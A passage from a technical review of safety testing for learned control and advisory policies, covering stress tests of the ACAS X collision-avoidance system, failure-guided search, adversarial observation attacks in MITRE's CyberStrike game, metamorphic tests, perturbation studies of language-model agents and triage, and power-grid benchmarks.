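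The bonus must be large enough that an improbable failure always scores higher than a probable safe flight. Without the miss distance d, an encounter in which the aircraft pass 600 feet apart would score no better than one in which they pass 6,000 feet apart, and the search would be close to random until it found its first failure.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that keeps a hidden memory of earlier steps, so the testers could neither read its state nor set it. But they could set the simulator's *random seed*, a number that determines what its random number generator produces. The same seeds in the same order always produce the same encounter. The algorithm therefore chooses a seed for each second, which the simulator turns into a disturbance. To return to an earlier moment, the algorithm restarts the encounter and replays the seeds that led there.

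To choose the seeds, the testers used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method known from computer Go. The tree records which seeds the algorithm has tried after which others. Each iteration simulates one encounter:

1. At a point that is already in the tree, the algorithm tries a new random seed if it has tried fewer than kN^α seeds there, where N is the number of visits to that point. With the study's settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, that allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. Otherwise it picks the known seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average return after that seed, n the number of times the algorithm has tried it, and c a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
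2. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
3. It uses the return to update the averages along the path, and stores the encounter if it is the best so far.

Every seed produces an ordinary draw from the disturbance model, so the search builds rare sequences out of individually plausible steps. This works well for failures that require several moderately unlikely events in a row, but less well for failures that depend on a single very rare event. A one-in-a-million disturbance would hardly ever appear among the few hundred seeds the algorithm tries at each step.

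The search returns the most likely failure it found, which may not be the most likely one that exists. Tree search is guaranteed to reach the optimum only as the number of iterations approaches infinity.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues ran a tree search from 100 two-aircraft situations, simulating 2,000 encounters from each. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. Random sampling with the same computing time found none.

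The researchers sorted the 18 cases by hand. Several depended on the pilot's reaction time. In one, ACAS X told the first pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The first aircraft was now below the other and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot's second reaction delay used up the remaining time, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter.

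In other cases, an aircraft turned so sharply that the time to closest approach suddenly shrank, or a pilot manoeuvred hard against the advice before starting to comply. Some involved two aircraft flying level at different altitudes until one abruptly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass. Most near collisions had more than one cause. In the altitude-crossing case, for example, the aircraft were also turning towards each other.

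ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by alerting earlier, but it would then alert more often in harmless encounters. Lee and colleagues considered the sudden manoeuvres too rare to justify the extra alerts.

The search also returned a probability density for each failure, which was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude crossing. These densities are useful only for ranking similar encounters. They aren't the probabilities of the encounters, because a density depends on the units of the disturbances, and multiplying dozens of densities can give a tiny or a huge number.

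The 18% figure is a *find rate*, the share of starting situations from which the search found at least one failure. Like the attack success rates discussed earlier, it rose with computing time and doesn't measure how often pilots would fly the failing sequences by chance. The starting situations also came from a distribution that makes near collisions likely. Random simulation of a later version of ACAS X, on encounters from the same statistical model, gave a rate of about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of the find rate.

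All these results depend on how Lee and colleagues modelled the cockpit. Their simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by bad measurements. It also could not find failures caused by pilots responding late or not at all, as real pilots sometimes do, because every simulated pilot complied fully with every advisory, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots well before an advisory. These alerts would probably prevent some of the sudden manoeuvres, so in this respect the simulation was harsher than reality.

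### What reached the developers

The team reported its findings to the developers of ACAS X while the system was still changing. A second set of tests, in which three aircraft converged on one point, gave the clearest example of a design flaw. The search found near collisions there in 25 of 100 situations.

In some of these failures, all three aircraft received advice to follow the same vertical rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft exchange messages in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. Here, all three received conflicting messages, so all three stayed level.

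The developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it. Its discovery is therefore some evidence that the search finds failures engineers take seriously, but weaker evidence of the search's value than a new discovery would have been. The three-aircraft situations were also artificial, with the aircraft spaced evenly around a circle and all heading for its centre, so the 25% figure is even less informative about risk than the 18% figure.

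### Cases where only the new system fails

An authority that is replacing one system with another needs to know whether the new one fails where the old one would have coped. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, adapted the method to this question. They ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and fed both the same seeds. If r is the final reward from before (R_E for a near collision, −d for a safe ending), the search maximises

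r(ACAS X) − r(TCAS) + Σ (log p₁ + log p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of the disturbances in the two simulators. The score is highest when the aircraft with ACAS X nearly collide, those with TCAS stay far apart, and both encounters are plausible.

The same seed produces the same disturbances only while the two encounters are identical. Once the systems give different advice, the aircraft move to different positions and the same seed can produce different disturbances, which may account for part of the difference in outcome.

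The search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best encounters from each (27,000 in total). It found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X, from only 10 of the starting situations. With the two systems' roles reversed, it found 39 near collisions that happened only with TCAS, from 22 starting situations.

Lee and colleagues note that 39 is 39% more than 28, in line with the safety gain in random simulations. It is better to compare starting situations, because encounters from the same start tend to be variations on one failure. By that count, TCAS did worse by 22 to 10. Thirty-two coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about one time in 20, so this is modest evidence that ACAS X is safer, and it still concerns how often the search found failures. The millions of random encounters provide stronger evidence.

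The individual cases are more informative than the totals. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts, but late advice is a disadvantage when aircraft climb or descend very fast. In one case, two aircraft were approaching each other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second each. ACAS X told both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened its original advice, which now brought the aircraft back toward each other. In the same encounter, TCAS gave no advice and the aircraft passed safely.

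TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS issued its first advice just as they crossed. Following it brought them closer together, so TCAS reversed it, but the pilots' delay led to a second crossing and then a third, where the near collision occurred. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by issuing its advice slightly earlier, without changing it afterward.

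### Learning from weaker versions of the same policy

Adaptive stress testing benefits from a measure of how close an episode came to failure, but many tasks have no obvious one. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that a low reward often indicates a near failure, but that every successful test in a standard pole-balancing task earns the same reward. In such cases, the paper spreads the tests evenly over the possible starting conditions.

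Uesato and colleagues guided their search with the agent's training log, because an agent fails often while it is still learning. They trained a neural network on this log to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions. They then ranked random starting conditions by predicted risk and ran the finished agent only on the riskiest.

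A simplified model explains why old failures can help. Suppose the chance of failure is the difficulty of the starting conditions multiplied by the weakness of the agent:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here x is the starting conditions and θ is the version of the agent. If earlier versions fail a thousand times as often as the final one, their log contains a thousand times as many failures per run from which to learn g. The search can rank starting conditions even if the final agent's weakness h remains almost unknown, because h is the same for all x.

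Uesato and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and on the humanoid that had learned to stand. They trained five agents for each task. The medians were:

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
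| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Each reduction is the median of the five individual ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the medians. In the last two rows, the target was an estimate that fell within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes. A developer who then ran another 300,000 episodes of random testing would still have had a 6 or 7% chance of seeing no fall. The gain was smaller in computing time than in episodes, because the predictor needs training. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall. The predictor took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes of training, so it was about 60 times as fast.

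To estimate the failure rate, the researchers used the predictor for importance sampling. They accepted each randomly drawn starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The square root gives the lowest variance when the outcome also depends on chance events that the tester can't control. The savings were 14-fold and 34-fold, far below those for finding one failure, because an estimate has to include all failures while a search can concentrate on the easiest one.

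Better estimates also help developers choose which version to deploy. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid agent during training and tried to find the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The predictor-based estimates soon identified the weaker versions and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable. Deploying the last version would have been a poor rule, because reliability rose and fell during training even though average performance usually improves.

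### Do weaker agents fail in the same ways?

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situations as its earlier versions did. Uesato and colleagues name this as their key assumption, and some of their results support it. Their estimates of the failure rate agreed with those from up to 20 million random episodes. This agreement would have been unlikely if the predictor had assigned a low risk to an important type of failure.

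In another experiment, they tried a simpler alternative to the predictor and reran the finished humanoid agents from the exact starting poses that had caused falls in training. For the median agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes, much sooner than random testing. For one of the five agents it found no failures, because that agent had learned to handle those particular poses, although it still fell from others.

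Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct check in *DreamTest*. Their data include the training log of an agent that parks a simulated car. They reran 4,547 of the logged situations with the finished agent. The agent parked successfully in 71 situations logged as failures and failed in 20 logged as successes. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

Those figures imply that the log held about 116 failures among these situations, and that the finished agent failed in about 65. It failed in roughly 39% of the situations where the log recorded a failure, compared with 0.45% of those where the log recorded a success. It was therefore more than 80 times as likely to fail where a failure had been recorded, which is why old failures are such a good guide for a search. But the 20 new failures make up about 30% of the finished agent's failures, and a tester who searched only where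 the log records failures would miss them.

A predictor can do better than this because it also learns from similar situations, but it can do worse if a late change in training creates a new kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues reduced this danger for the humanoid with a predictor that compares each pose with the 32 most similar poses in the log and assigns a higher risk to poses that resemble none of them.

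*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes two ways to correct the predictor during the test, using results from the agent under test. The method retrains the network when there are many results, but leaves the network unchanged and reweights its predictions when there are few. The method's performance still depends on starting with a reasonable predictor.

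Xu and colleagues train the predictor on every step of each logged episode, whereas earlier versions learned only from the starting conditions and the final outcome. Their system can therefore predict how a new episode would unfold and estimate whether it would end in failure. With the same number of simulator runs, it found 29% more new failures than the best competing method in parking, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more in driving. They did not count exact repeats of logged failures, since a search that only replayed known failures would otherwise look successful.

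### Unavoidable and repeated failures

A search that looks only for failures often finds ones that are useless to engineers. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, which simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. The search algorithm controlled the pedestrians' movements and the amount of noise in the cars' sensors. In all 25 failures it found with the standard reward, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked into it.

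These failures have two separate faults. No driving policy could have prevented them, and after the first one the other 24 added almost nothing.

To address the first fault, the researchers changed the definition of failure. They counted a collision only if the car had broken a published set of driving rules, which specifies safe distances and proper braking, for more than a set share of the episode. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the original search mostly found collisions in which the car had behaved properly. When the search used the new definition, the car was at least partly to blame in every collision it found. In one, sensor noise kept the car from braking at all when a pedestrian stepped out.

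To discourage repetition, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures that differ from earlier ones. The bonus is the average distance between the new path and the paths in the failures found so far, measured at corresponding points. With the bonus, the 25 failures in the scenario with two cars included 15 caused by a pedestrian, 4 in which the leading car braked too little and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. The bonus therefore revealed two new weaknesses, but pedestrians still caused more than half of the failures. Fixing both faults would require both changes, and they left combining them for later work.

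Some tasks have no rules for assigning blame, but testers can still show that a failure was avoidable by finding another policy that succeeds in the same situation. Differential stress testing uses the older system as the other policy. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses an independently trained policy and discards every failure that this policy shares. For a grid assistant, this check would discard evenings when so many lines trip that no sequence of switching could help. It would also discard avoidable failures that both policies share, which may be common if engineers trained them in the same simulator.

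More recent searches build variety into the objective. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) uses a failure predictor like that of Uesato and colleagues and searches for situations that are predicted to be high-risk and differ greatly from those already tried. Different starting conditions can still lead to similar failures, so Xu and colleagues grouped failures by how the episodes unfolded. Whether they divided the failures into 2 groups, 40, or almost any number in between, their method found failures in the most groups.

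### When guided search is worth the effort

Random testing performs better against search methods than the results so far suggest. Kang and colleagues compared it with five search methods on three tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs, and driving in simulated city traffic. Each method had 12 hours per task.

On the two simpler tasks, random testing found more distinct failures than four of the five methods. It could run many more tests because no time was spent choosing them. Only MDPFuzz, a simple method that makes small changes to promising starting conditions, found more, with 5,861 failures against 5,731 on the hill task and 11,945 against 8,026 on the walking task. In city traffic, where each test has 66 variables, three of the five methods beat random testing. MDPFuzz found 291 failures on average, compared with 157 for random testing, but its results varied widely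 between runs.

These gains are tiny compared with a factor of 3,100, mainly because the policies in this study failed much more often. They failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random tests, while the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues fell once in 110,000 episodes. If one random test in 60 finds a failure, a better search can't save many tests. The study gives little indication of how the five methods would perform on a policy that almost never fails, which is when a developer needs them.

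Its other findings are more relevant to rare failures. Different methods rarely found failures from the same starting conditions, so a failure that one search misses may be easy for another to find. The method that found the most failures did not find the most kinds. In city traffic, the failures that MDPFuzz found fell into only 2 groups by behaviour, compared with about 6 for random testing and about 10 for a method based on a generative model.

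### Sampling many distinct failures

Some newer methods try to sample from the whole distribution of failures instead of looking for one failure at a time, so that each kind appears about as often as it would among real failures. The older cross-entropy method repeatedly samples disturbances, selects those that come closest to failure, and adjusts the proposal distribution to produce more like them. This tends to narrow the search too early.

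A search can miss an entire kind of failure, as Delecki and colleagues show with a simulated pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. The method's estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low on average, about what one would expect from missing one of two equally likely kinds of failure.

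The paper's own method learned both directions and came within 6% of the true value on average. It keeps a collection of simulated episodes and proposes replacements for them. A new episode is more likely to replace an old one if it is closer to a true sample of failures. Near misses count as partial failures, so they can guide the search before it finds a real failure. A neural network then learns from the collection which disturbance to apply in each state.

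The new method was also tested on a simulated system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, with a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000. With 50,000 episodes, enough for random sampling to produce about one expected failure, estimates of that probability were off by an average of 54% with random sampling and 18% with the new method. The new method steered the other aircraft into collisions from both above and below, whereas the cross-entropy method mostly produced approaches from below.

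Diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, can also represent several kinds of failure at once. They start with random noise and remove it in steps until a sequence of disturbances remains. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* compared more than 1,000 generated failures per scenario with failures from random simulation. By a standard measure of coverage, 80% of the failures from random simulation had a generated failure close to them. The diffusion model scored 0.89 on a second measure, which rates how well samples concentrate where those failures are common, and the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method largely missed two regions that contained many of the failures from random simulation.

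This comparison was possible only because random simulation produced enough real failures to serve as a reference. For a policy that fails once in ten million episodes, testers would not have that reference and could not easily tell whether the generator had missed some failures.

Diffusion models can also miss some kinds of failure in practice. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) used one to generate sensor errors that make a car collide with another at a four-way intersection. The researchers first trained a single model for all four scenarios, but the training data were unbalanced and the model missed collisions with cars from some of the roads, so they trained a separate model for each scenario. A missing road is easy to spot when there are only four, but a power grid can fail in far more ways, and its testers would first have to decide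 which scenarios need their own model.

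## Experiments that corrupt what a policy observes

The search that found near collisions with ACAS X gave the system perfect sensors, so it could not show how the system's advice changes when a reading is false. To study this, testers change what the policy observes but not the simulated world itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists observations as one of five points where an attacker can interfere with a reinforcement-learning system, along with the environment, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Bissey and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, designed a procedure for testing decision-support systems this way before deployment and tried it on CyberStrike, a computer game they built for the purpose.

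### How the test works

In CyberStrike, a policy directs four "blue" units against a network of eight "red" nodes and wins by hacking one target node. Some red nodes defend others, and if a blue unit tries to hack a defended node, the policy loses that unit for the rest of the episode. In the experiments, R1 and R2 defend the target, R3 defends R2, R4 defends R3, and the remaining three nodes defend R1, so the policy has to hack all the other nodes before it can safely attack the target. The layout is hidden at the start, but one blue unit can eavesdrop on a node without risk to learn which others defend it. A good policy therefore eavesdrops first, then works inwards from the undefended nodes.

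The policy observes 100 numbers. Of these, 64 describe what it knows about the layout, with one number for each possible link between a defender and a defended node. The test has four steps:

1. The testers freeze a trained policy and record 10,000 observations from its episodes. They make 5% of the actions random so that the record includes unusual situations.
2. They change one of the 100 numbers in one observation and check whether the policy's action changes. Doing this for every number in every observation takes a million attacks.
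3. If the action changes, they simulate the rest of the episode with correct observations.
4. They compare the end of the episode with the end of the same episode without the attack.

Skipping attacks that leave the action unchanged does not affect the results here, because a false observation can affect the game only through the policy's action. It could affect the results for a policy with memory, because a false observation could then influence a later action.

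The third step takes most of the computing time. The time it takes is proportional to the number of attacks that change the action, multiplied by the average number of time steps left in the episode. If half of the million attacks change the action and ten time steps remain on average, the simulator must compute 5 million time steps. For the four-week grid episodes described earlier, with about 4,000 time steps left on average, it would have to compute 2 billion. Bissey and colleagues therefore simulate only a sample, drawn to include enough attacks from every group of interest.

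They also limit each episode to one false value at one step. If each step has 100 values and each value has one alternative, a 20-step episode allows 2,000 such attacks, but 1.9 million attacks that change one value at each of two steps. A policy that withstands any one false value may still fail when a sensor stays faulty for half an hour, as in the power-grid tests of Tjhay and colleagues.

The *property impact* of an attack is the difference it makes to a result the testers chose in advance, such as the number of red nodes still working at the end. If three nodes survive with the attack and none without it, the impact is +3. When hacks can fail by chance, the testers repeat both versions of the episode and average the difference over all pairs of runs. For a yes/no result such as winning, Bissey and colleagues suggest measuring how often the two versions end differently. That measure needs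 a baseline because some pairs will end differently by chance. If the policy wins 90% of its episodes with or without the attack, 18% of the pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) will end differently.

### Choosing the false value

To calculate false observations, the MITRE team uses the *fast gradient sign method*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced to fool image classifiers. The tester picks an action a* that the policy should be tricked into taking and calculates

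o = s − ε · sign(∇ₛ J(s, a*))

Here s is the true observation, o is the false one, and J is a loss that is small when the network strongly prefers a*. The gradient ∇ₛJ measures how the loss responds to each input, and the sign function keeps only the direction. Every input therefore moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction strengthens the network's preference for a*. Goodfellow and colleagues' original version has a plus sign and uses the correct answer instead of a*, so it pushes the network away from that answer without targeting a particular mistake.

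One explanation for the method's success is that neural networks behave much like weighted sums. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. Moving every input by 0.01 in the worst direction changes the score by 0.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.05. Random sensor noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack.

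An attack on a single input would move the same score by only 0.005, so the false value usually has to be far from the true one. In CyberStrike, most inputs have only a few possible settings, so a tester could try them all without calculating a gradient or knowing the policy's weights.

Stronger methods than this one also exist. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that its inventors designed it for speed and that several smaller steps work better than one large one. The MITRE framework accepts any method of calculating the false values, so testers can use a slower, stronger one.

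A powerful attack may still be unrealistic. Bissey and colleagues propose three rough criteria:

- The false observation must be one that could occur in the simulated world. A circuit breaker can't be half open.
- The attack may change only a known and preferably small set of values, so that it resembles a faulty sensor.
- Attacks with a severe effect should be rare within an episode. The measure of severity is how far the attack changes what an expert would do and what happens next.

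Changing one value once per episode satisfies the last two criteria, while the first requires knowledge of the particular simulator. The criteria can exclude absurd cases, but they can't turn the results into a failure rate because none of them gives the probability of an attack.

### Which values matter, and when

For one policy, the researchers ranked all 100 observed values by how many additional red nodes survived when each value was attacked. Eight of the ten most damaging values were entries in the layout of the defences, and the most damaging of all records whether R3 defends R2. If a false value hides that link, the policy may send a unit against R2 while R3 is still defending it, and lose the unit.

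Developers can use this ranking to decide which data connections to protect or duplicate first. They also need to know how often corrupting each value changes the action, because the test completes only the episodes in which the action changed. A value that rarely changes the action but does great damage when it does could rank above one that often causes moderate damage.

The effect also depended on timing. False values for the link between R3 and R2 did the most damage at steps 10 and 15, but in the first two steps they helped the policy, and fewer red nodes survived than without an attack. Bissey and colleagues see this as a sign of how dynamic learned policies are, but the rules of the game suggest a simpler reason. At the start, the policy doesn't know the layout, so the entry is "unknown". Changing it to "R3 defends R2" gives the policy correct information it would otherwise have had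 to discover. A changed action can also be an improvement because the policy isn't perfect, as its training stopped when it won 90% of its episodes.

A tester who measures only how often an attack changes the action would count these early attacks as successes. Simulating the rest of the episode takes a lot of computation, but it separates harmful changes from harmless or helpful ones.

### Do attacks transfer to other policies?

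An attacker who lacks the weights of the policy in use could train a similar policy and design false observations to fool it. *Transferability* is the extent to which such observations also fool the policy in use. Goodfellow and colleagues found substantial transferability between classifiers of handwritten digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of images altered using its own gradient and 40.9% of those altered using another network's gradient.

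Bissey and colleagues tested whether attacks built against one CyberStrike policy (the source) transferred to others, using five policies in all. They trained three with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns how probable each action should be, and two with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. The policies also differed in how reliably hacks worked during training. Each attack was meant to make a policy either do nothing or take the action that the source policy had used most disproportionately in episodes it lost.

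Whether an attack produced the attacker's intended action depended more on the policy under attack than on the policy that supplied the gradient. When the two DQN policies were attacked using their own gradients, one took the intended action in 45.8% of cases and the other in 2.3%. Neither took it under attacks transferred from other policies. The A2C policies rarely took the intended action, but did so about as often under transferred attacks as under attacks designed for them.

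Keeping a DQN policy's weights secret might therefore protect it from an attacker who wants one particular action, but not necessarily from one who only wants to cause a mistake, because a transferred attack can change the action without producing the intended one. For the A2C policies, secrecy appears to offer little protection from either attacker.

These results don't establish that one training algorithm is safer than the other. The two DQN policies differ by a factor of 20, and two examples are too few to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the training conditions. The 45.8% also needs a comparison with unattacked play, because one of the intended actions was, by design, something the policy already did when it was losing. Each of the four units can attack any of eight nodes or none, which gives 6,561 possible joint actions. Two policies may therefore have no bad action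 in common, so a transferred attack could cause serious mistakes without producing the intended action.

### A map of weak regions

A list of a million attacks is hard to interpret, so the framework also includes a map of the observations. For each recorded observation, the testers save the 256 activations of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network computes its output. A standard technique called t-SNE then places the observations on a plane so that those the network processes similarly lie close together. The testers colour each point by how much attacks on that observation change the result of the episode.

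On the CyberStrike map, episodes start at the upper left and end at the lower right. Attacks in a dense region at the upper right seldom changed the number of surviving red nodes, but attacks in sparse regions on the left often did. Bissey and colleagues suggest that the policy is weak in the sparse regions because it met few such situations in training. This is plausible, but the training log would be a better way to check, since the recordings were made after training and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve density. The map's colours are easier to trust than its gaps because they come from simulated episodes.

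An earlier MITRE toolkit adds more detail to such maps. The toolkit, described in *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023), groups the points into clusters and compares the policy's average confidence, expected return and actual reward in each. It was applied to a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. In one cluster of final states, the policy predicted a low return and crashed. In another, it predicted a high return but flew off the edge of the simulated area. The second kind of failure is more dangerous in a policy that advises people, because its estimates give the user no warning. The toolkit also shows which actions lead from one cluster to another, so a developer can trace how the policy reaches a failure. Clusters like these could be used to warn users, although a dispatcher would need them described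 in terms of loads and switches rather than activations.

### Exact worst cases in small models

CyberStrike is a small, invented world, and in a small enough world a computer can calculate exactly the worst possible effect of false observations. The MITRE experiments didn't do this. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of calculation with *model checking*, which builds every state the policy can reach and computes the probability of a chosen outcome. The MITRE team took the idea of property impact from that work.

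For each state, the method collects all the actions that the policy might take if one observed value were off by up to ε. It then finds the choice of actions that makes the bad outcome most likely over the whole episode. If P is the normal probability of the outcome and P* the worst one under attack, the policy counts as robust when

|P* − P| ≤ α

where α is the largest change that the tester is willing to accept. The attacker may interfere at every step, unlike in the CyberStrike experiments.

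The table compares the exact worst-case increase in the probability of the outcome with the increase that the fast gradient sign method achieved.

| False value | Outcome | Exact worst case | Gradient attack on this value | Gradient attack on all values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: fuel level | Runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Taxi: "job done" signal | Drives around forever with a passenger on board | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
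| Power grid: non-renewable output | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Stock trading: selling price | Bankruptcy | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A false fuel reading can guarantee that the taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board, but the gradient attack on all values never causes this failure. The taxi must first behave competently enough to pick up a passenger, and it may never do so if all its data is misleading. A tester who relied on the gradient attack would have concluded that the policy was safe. On the power grid, the same attack does slightly more damage than the exact worst case for one value, because it can falsify every value at once.

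Model checking needs a complete description of the world and runs out of memory when there are too many states, which rules it out for a national power grid. CyberStrike might be small enough. It has about a million possible states, since each red node is either hacked or not, its defenders are either known or unknown, and each blue unit is either available or lost. An exact calculation would show how many weaknesses the gradient attacks missed.

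Gross and colleagues also tried to repair the taxi policy, a step the MITRE researchers left for later. They trained it for another 5,000 episodes while falsifying the "job done" signal. The impact of that attack fell from 0.19 to 0, but the impact of attacks on every other observed value rose to 1. A developer who repeated only the original test would have missed these increases and concluded that the repair had fully worked.

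### Changes that should make no difference

Most of these tests require someone to decide which outcomes are bad. *Benign perturbations* avoid this because they change only information that shouldn't affect the decision. In CyberStrike, whether A defends B stops mattering once the policy has hacked either of them, because the policy has no reason to attack a hacked B again and a hacked A can't strike back. Bissey and colleagues allow frequent changes to such entries within an episode, since an ideal policy would act the same way despite them.

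This is a useful test for a decision-support system because the tester doesn't have to know the best action, only that it should stay the same. The tester can also often detect a fault without simulating the rest of the episode. If the policy's action changes, the policy probably relies on a pattern that happened to accompany success in training. The fault may be harmless where two actions are equally good, so the tester still has to simulate the consequences to judge its severity. The CyberStrike paper explains the idea but gives no separate results for it.

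Software engineers call this kind of test *metamorphic*. It checks whether two outputs relate as expected when nobody can say what either should be. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool for running metamorphic tests, searches for failures and attacks on observations. The tool wraps the two functions that most simulators share, one that starts an episode and one that advances it by a step, so testers can insert their own changes without rewriting the simulator.

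A policy that can balance a pole on a moving cart from a difficult starting position should also succeed when the pole starts closer to upright. In one demonstration, the tool found more than 100 cases in which a policy didn't. In another demonstration, fast gradient sign attacks targeted a policy that drives a weak car out of a valley. They changed the policy's actions mainly at the start and while the car was building momentum.

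Both are standard toy problems. *Gimitest*'s developers have not yet studied it with external simulators, such as driving simulators. It also can't yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limitation for tests that may need billions of simulated steps.

### Language-model advisers

Bissey and colleagues suggested that testers could apply the same analysis to systems based on language models by changing text instead of numbers. Later studies have used two parts of the approach, comparing runs with and without a corrupted input and making changes that should not matter.

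In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on multi-step office tasks. They altered one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work, or the descriptions of the software tools. Each alteration removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, and a second model checked that the task was still solvable. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on tasks from banking, consulting and law, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on a set of software tasks.

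On the professional tasks, adding irrelevant material, which is close to a benign perturbation, harmed performance more than removing information or introducing errors. Performance on clean inputs was also a poor predictor of performance on altered ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0 on the clean professional tasks and 47.0 on the altered ones, while the related DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

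The researchers also read 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with an altered input although it had completed the same task with the clean one. In 27 of these runs, the model's output contained no expression of doubt about any value or conclusion. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to carry a false value through to the final answer. Each model attempted each version of a task only once, so some of these failures may be due to chance, and repeating the clean runs would show how many.

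Medical triage is closer to the kind of advice a professional might receive. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models and ten physicians whether a patient could manage at home, needed an appointment, or needed a test or referral. They then changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the description in a more emotional or hesitant tone.

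The rules of a game determine which information is irrelevant, but in medicine a more anxious description might be a real symptom. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points, and the worst model's fell by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this comparison favours them because the selection removed the cases in which the majority recommendation changed.

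All five models are old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. The method carries over to other fields. A grid company could show experienced dispatchers two versions of the same situation, keep the pairs for which they make the same decision, and check whether the assistant's recommendation also stays the same. Like the triage study and the CyberStrike experiments, this would test the assistant alone, without a person who could reject its advice. Whether a person would catch an error depends partly on where their own information comes from. A dispatcher whose screen shows the same false reading is less likely to notice the error than one who can check it against an independent measurement.

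## Tests of power-grid assistants under false data and line outages

Researchers have tested power-grid policies under both false readings and line outages. Most of these tests use one simulator, Grid2Op, and its rules strongly affect the results.

### The congestion task and its competitions

The French transmission operator RTE publishes Grid2Op as open-source software. A policy has to keep each line's *loading* (its flow divided by its limit) from staying above 1. In the 2026 benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, a line disconnects if it is overloaded for more than three five-minute steps in a row, or immediately if its loading exceeds 2. The episode ends early if a generator or a group of customers loses its connection.

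Besides opening and closing lines, a policy can split a substation. Each substation has two busbars, conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. The policy splits the substation by moving some of these connections to the second busbar, which changes the routes the current takes. By default, a policy can change one substation and one line per step. The simulator handles voltage and keeps generation equal to demand.

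RTE launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to attract machine-learning researchers to this task. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) traces how the competitions became harder. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced another round for 2026, alongside competitions in railway and air traffic management.

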